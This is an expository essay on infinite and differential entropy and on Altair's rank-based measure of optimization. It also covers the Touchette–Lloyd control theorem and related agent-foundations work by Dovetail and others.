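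Distributions with heavier tails can have infinite entropy. Mishura and Ralchenko give the density ln 2/(x ln² x) for x above 2, for which the probability of exceeding x is 1/log x. Half the probability lies beyond 4, a quarter beyond 16, an eighth beyond 256 and a sixteenth beyond 65,536. Beyond 4, h(x) is greater than log x, so the range from 4 to 16, with probability 1/4, adds at least ¼ × 2, or half a bit, to the average of h(x). Each later range has half the probability of the one before and twice the minimum log x, so it also adds at least half a bit, and the average is infinite. Wider bins don't make it finite, because the infinity comes from how far the distribution extends and not from its fine detail.

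Another of their examples shows why Rényi's condition is necessary, though CommIT states the same limit without it. The density has a spike just above every whole number k from 2 upwards. Each spike's height is proportional to k, and its probability is proportional to 1/(k ln² k). The spikes become so tall and thin that ⟨h⟩ is minus infinity. But rounding down turns each spike into a single whole number, which gives the distribution whose average entropy is infinite. Bins of width 1 therefore have infinite entropy, and subdividing them cannot reduce it, while the formula gives minus infinity for every width.

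The comparison still works at a single value, even though the average number of bits under the heavy-tailed distribution is infinite. At x = 16, the heavy-tailed density is about 4.6 times the Cauchy density, so identifying 16 takes about 2.2 more bits under the Cauchy distribution.

Many physical systems also avoid infinite averages. In classical mechanics, a particle's velocity has no upper limit, but if its average kinetic energy is finite, so is the variance of its velocity. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the largest ⟨h⟩, so the tails can't make the average infinite.

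## What does this contribute to measuring optimization?

Altair studied entropy to understand optimization. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (June 2023) describes optimization as something steering a system's state into a smaller part of its state space. A smaller part holds fewer states, so optimization in this sense is a decrease in entropy.

The agenda aims to define optimization, measure it, and then understand agents, which Altair treats as optimizers that also have something like a model of the world. Altair took up the subject out of concern about powerful AI and hopes the theory will eventually help people tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an optimizer or an agent.

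### Scoring a state by its rank

Altair had already proposed a measure of optimization in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (March 2023), building on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The measure requires a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what an observer expects of the system, and an ordering, which ranks the states from worst to best and allows ties.

Altair illustrates both with space probes landing on a foggy planet. An observer who can't see the ground expects each probe to stay roughly where it lands, but the probes roll a long way and cluster in the craters that cover the planet. If positions are ranked by elevation, with the lowest ranked first, a probe at the bottom of a crater has reached a position that this observer thought improbable. An observer with a map would have expected it and would measure much less optimization. Craters have no preferences,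 so the example also shows that the ranking doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences.

The absolute optimization of a state x is

log 1/P(a state ranked at least as high as x).

With eight equally likely states and no ties, this gives:

| Place from the top | Probability of ranking at least as high | Absolute optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
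| 4 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 bits |
| 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 bits |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| 8 | 8/8 | 0 bits |

Relative optimization is the difference between two of these scores. A system that moves from fourth place to first gains 2 bits, and it loses them if it moves back. Steps near the top count for more. Moving from second to first gains 1 bit, but moving from eighth to seventh gains only 0.19.

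Ties lower the scores. Three coin flips also have eight equally likely outcomes, but if they are ranked only by the number of heads, the three outcomes with two heads share a rank. Half of all outcomes have at least two heads, so an outcome with two heads scores 1 bit, while three heads still scores 3 bits.

Altair expects relative optimization to be more useful than absolute optimization. He compares absolute optimization to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points. A state picked at random has an even chance of beating the median, so in a sense the "default" score is one bit, and Altair is unsure how to feel about that.

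### The same score on a continuum

If the prior is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and higher numbers rank higher, a quarter of the probability lies at or above 0.75, so 0.75 scores 2 bits. The exact value 0.75 has probability zero and infinite entropy, but its score is finite because it depends on the probability of the whole range from 0.75 to 1. Only 1, the highest-ranked number, has an infinite score.

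A reader of the draft asked what happens when an event of probability zero occurs, as one does whenever someone draws a random real number. Altair answered by reversing this example so that 0 was the exceptional value, and he accepted the infinity there, since landing exactly on the one best point would be infinitely surprising.

The score also works on unbounded spaces. The heavy-tailed distribution from the previous section has infinite average entropy even in wide bins. Its probability of exceeding x is 1/log x, so if larger numbers rank higher, x scores log log x, which is 2 bits for 16 and 4 bits for 65,536. The average score is about 1.44 bits, as it is for every continuous distribution without ties, because the score depends only on a state's percentile.

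For the same reason, a change of variable that preserves the ordering does not affect the scores, as Altair notes in a footnote. Squaring every number moves 0.75 to 0.5625, but a quarter of the probability still lies above it. Differential entropy, by contrast, changed when the numbers were squared.

In another footnote, Altair describes absolute optimization as the negentropy of the macrostate "at least as good as x", and offers this as a way to formalize the idea that entropy and optimization are opposites. For x = 0.75, that macrostate is a quarter of the space, which gives a score of 2 bits. As in the earlier examples, this is a finite difference between two infinite entropies.

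The footnote needs more care when the prior is uneven. In the *Guess Who?* deck where the opponent picks Susan half the time, suppose Susan ranks highest. She scores log 2, or 1 bit, but learning that the card is Susan lowers Shannon's entropy from 1.75 bits to 0. The score matches the drop in entropy only if the approximating points follow the prior, so that Susan gets half of them. In the terms of the previous section, absolute optimization is the relative entropy of the prior restricted to "at least as good as x" from the prior itself, which also explains why it doesn't depend on coordinates.

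Altair's measure of optimization mostly avoids the problem that "Dealing with infinite entropy" addresses, because it uses the probability of a set of states, which is usually above zero even when each individual state has probability zero. The entropy post helps readers interpret the score as a loss of entropy, but they don't need it to calculate the score.

### Where infinity returns

The score can still grow without limit when the target is a single point. Suppose a program searches the interval from −1 to 1 for the number 0, with a uniform prior and closer numbers ranked higher. A result at distance d from 0 scores log 1/d, so the score rises by one bit each time the program halves the distance. That seems right for a search that keeps improving, and the score is infinite only if the program finds 0 exactly.

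Choosing the ordering after seeing the outcome is a more serious problem, because someone could rank whatever state the system ended up in above all others. In the eight-state example, every outcome would then score 3 bits. In a continuous space, the top-ranked state would have probability zero, so a pebble would score infinitely many bits wherever it came to rest.

Altair addresses this in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, also from March 2023, arguing that a nearly identical puzzle already has a solution in probability theory. A fair coin is exactly as likely to land heads twenty times in a row as to produce any other sequence of twenty flips, yet twenty heads convince people that the coin isn't fair, because they have another explanation available. Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads. That coin is certain to produce twenty heads, while a fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance,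 so after twenty heads the odds are about a thousand to one that the coin is rigged.

A disorderly sequence doesn't have the same effect. A coin could be rigged to produce exactly that sequence, but there would have to be a million such coins, one for each sequence. If those coins share a prior probability of one in a thousand, each gets about a billionth, so seeing the sequence leaves the odds in favor of a fair coin unchanged.

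Altair applies the same reasoning to orderings. Before anyone looks at the state, it is reasonable to hypothesize a mechanism that steers towards a special-looking state, but not one that steers towards a particular arbitrary state. Altair explains "special-looking" using Kolmogorov complexity (shortest-program length), where every program counts as a hypothesis and shorter programs get more prior probability. The binary digits of pi look random, but a short program prints them, so a coin whose flips produced them would be suspicious. Altair adds that an optimizer containing a representation of its own target can't have an arbitrarily complicated target, because the optimizer is only part of the system whose state it is changing.

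This is a good reply to the objection, but it isn't a finished method. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the comparison also requires a model of how the system behaves when nothing is optimizing it. The draft breaks off into notes, including a reminder to write the section on how Kolmogorov complexity covers all computable targets at once. The draft also suggests checking whether a process reaches its target in other environments, and looking inside the process for sensors, actuators and an explicit goal.

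Altair told a reader that the test was meant to use lossless compression. Almost no real number has a finite description to compress, but rounding avoids this problem for continuous systems. If the final state is a number between 0 and 1 rounded to k binary digits, ranking it alone at the top gives it a score of k bits under a uniform prior. For a typical number, specifying that state also takes about k bits, so the net score stays near zero as k grows. For 1/3, whose digits follow a simple rule, the description hardly lengthens, so the net score keeps rising. This calculation isn't in the draft, but it follows the rule from Altair's entropy post of subtracting before taking the limit.

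### How much must a controller know?

Altair and Alfred Harwood now lead Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are). When Dovetail advertised fellowships in 2025, it had a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and planned for the two to lead four to six others. It was recruiting again in April 2026, according to a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026). Dovetail's *Our research agenda* still lists an optimizer's strength among the properties that might separate safe AI systems from dangerous ones. But much of the group's recent work is about whether something that reliably brings about an outcome must contain information about its surroundings, which Altair calls part of the agent structure problem.

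Two LessWrong posts from December 2025 present a theorem that partly answers this. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it a quarter of a century earlier, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). An environment starts in a random state X, a policy chooses an action A, and the two together lead to a final state Y. The posts call a policy "blind" if its action is independent of X and "sighted" otherwise. The theorem states that

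H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

The left side is the entropy reduction. B is the largest reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the mutual information between state and action, which is the average number of bits someone learns about the starting state by seeing the action. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the environment.

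Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller cannot reduce the entropy, because flipping a random switch leaves it random, so B is 0. A controller that reads the switch and flips it only when it is at 1 always leaves it at 0. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, the action reveals the starting position, and the theorem holds with equality (1 = 0 + 1). If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, the controller gets only half a bit of information and removes only that much entropy.

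The proof treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones. Whenever the policy takes a particular action, it behaves like a blind policy that always takes that action, but with a narrower range of starting states, so it can reduce the entropy by at most B. The narrowing lowers the starting entropy by I(X;A) bits on average. Combining the occasions again can only raise the final entropy, which gives the inequality.

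This is why B has to cover every starting distribution, not only the actual one. *Proof Explained*, the second of the two posts, describes an environment in which the policy has to name a five-bit string. A correct answer resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose the string starts as one of two equally likely values. A policy that sees the string removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best blind policy guesses one of the two values and raises the entropy by about 2.48 bits. If B were −2.48, the theorem would imply that 1 ≤ −1.48, which is false. The correct B is 0, which a blind policy achieves when there is only one possible starting string.

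The theorem gives only a minimum, and a policy can use much more information than that. In another of the post's examples, a policy uses four bits of information about the string but reduces the entropy by only 2.17 bits. Subtracting B, which is 1 here, an observer could infer only that the policy uses at least 1.17 bits. Testing the same policy on a better-chosen set of starting strings raises the minimum to 3 bits.

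### The theorem on continuous spaces

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, state the theorem for variables with finitely many values. A continuous variable fixed at one exact point has a differential entropy of minus infinity, so they divide the space into small cells to define control of a continuous system.

They also apply the theorem directly to real numbers. Suppose X is uniform on an interval of width 1, and a sensor reports which eighth of the interval contains it. The controller shifts the middle of that eighth to 0. The final state is uniform on an interval of width 1/8, so the differential entropy falls from 0 to −3. The sensor supplied log 8 = 3 bits, and blind shifts cannot change the entropy, so the theorem again holds with equality. With an exact sensor, the information supplied and the entropy removed would both be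 infinite, so comparing them would be uninformative.

"Dealing with infinite entropy" is about this kind of comparison. The exact starting and final states both have infinite entropy, but the log n terms cancel and leave a difference of 3 bits. The comparison also depends on the choice of coordinates. An action that halves every positive number lowers the differential entropy by 1 bit without using any information. On a logarithmic scale, the same action shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the entropy unchanged. Mutual information is the same on both scales, but the entropy reduction and B are not, so anyone who applies the theorem to a continuous system has to say which scale they are using.

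Another weakness of entropy reduction as a measure of optimization is that it ignores the ordering of states. A controller that always leaves the switch at 1 scores as well as one that always leaves it at 0, even if only 0 is useful. In 2026, a Dovetail fellow addressed this by using relative entropy to measure how far the outcomes are from a goal distribution. In one example, a person must go out suitably dressed for the weather and succeeds 99% of the time. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem can't show that this person knows anything about the weather, because someone who always stays at home has a perfectly predictable outcome and so reduces entropy even more. The fellow's theorem can, because staying at home never achieves the goal.

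The new bound resembles the old one but adds a correction term, which the fellow shows is unavoidable. Both bounds are for finite variables. Using relative entropy in a continuous version would remove the dependence on coordinates, but the relative entropy between a goal of one exact point and any smooth distribution of outcomes would still be infinite.

### Entropy in a reversible world

The switch example seems to destroy 1 bit of entropy, which the reversible laws of physics don't allow. Daniel C explains where the entropy can go in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), a post that grew out of work with Aram Ebtekar. An agent can release it into the environment as heat or absorb it into its own memory by measuring the system. It can also use information it already has. If a controller's memory already matches the switch, the two together have 1 bit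 of entropy. Resetting the switch leaves 0 bits in the switch and 1 bit in the memory, so the total is the same.

Daniel C prefers to measure a state's entropy by its Kolmogorov complexity, on the grounds that a system's capacity to do work shouldn't depend on an observer's beliefs. Daniel C's post doesn't treat infinite entropy separately. It divides a continuous space of positions and momenta into cells and defines each cell's entropy relative to its volume, which the laws of classical mechanics preserve. For small cells, probability divided by volume is the density, so the probabilistic version of this entropy is log 1/p(x), which is the same as Altair's h(x) and doesn't depend on the size of the cells.

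### A finite difference in Altair's own work

The closest thing to an application of the 2023 entropy post is a Dovetail paper, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. In it, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much one can learn about an environment from the policy that performs best in it. Their environments have n states with m possible actions in each, and every action leads to each possible next state with some probability. With three states and two actions, describing an environment takes twelve real numbers, so specifying one exactly would take infinitely many bits.

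A policy in this setting assigns one action to each state, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is the best policy in exactly one eighth of the space of environments, ignoring ties, which have probability zero. This follows from symmetry, since swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favors one policy into an equally probable environment that favors another. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the space to an eighth of its volume and lowers its differential entropy by 3 bits. With n states and m actions, the entropy falls by n log m bits for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. The proof assumes a uniform prior (or one with the same symmetry) and covers only perfectly optimal policies without randomness or memory.

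The calculation subtracts one differential entropy from another, as Altair did in 2023. Harwood and colleagues note that differential entropy can depend on the choice of coordinates, but that mutual information does not because it is a relative entropy. They cite a standard textbook for the first point and don't cite "Dealing with infinite entropy". The Touchette–Lloyd posts and Daniel C don't mention it either, and Altair's own draft on measuring optimization refers readers only to the earlier introduction to entropy.
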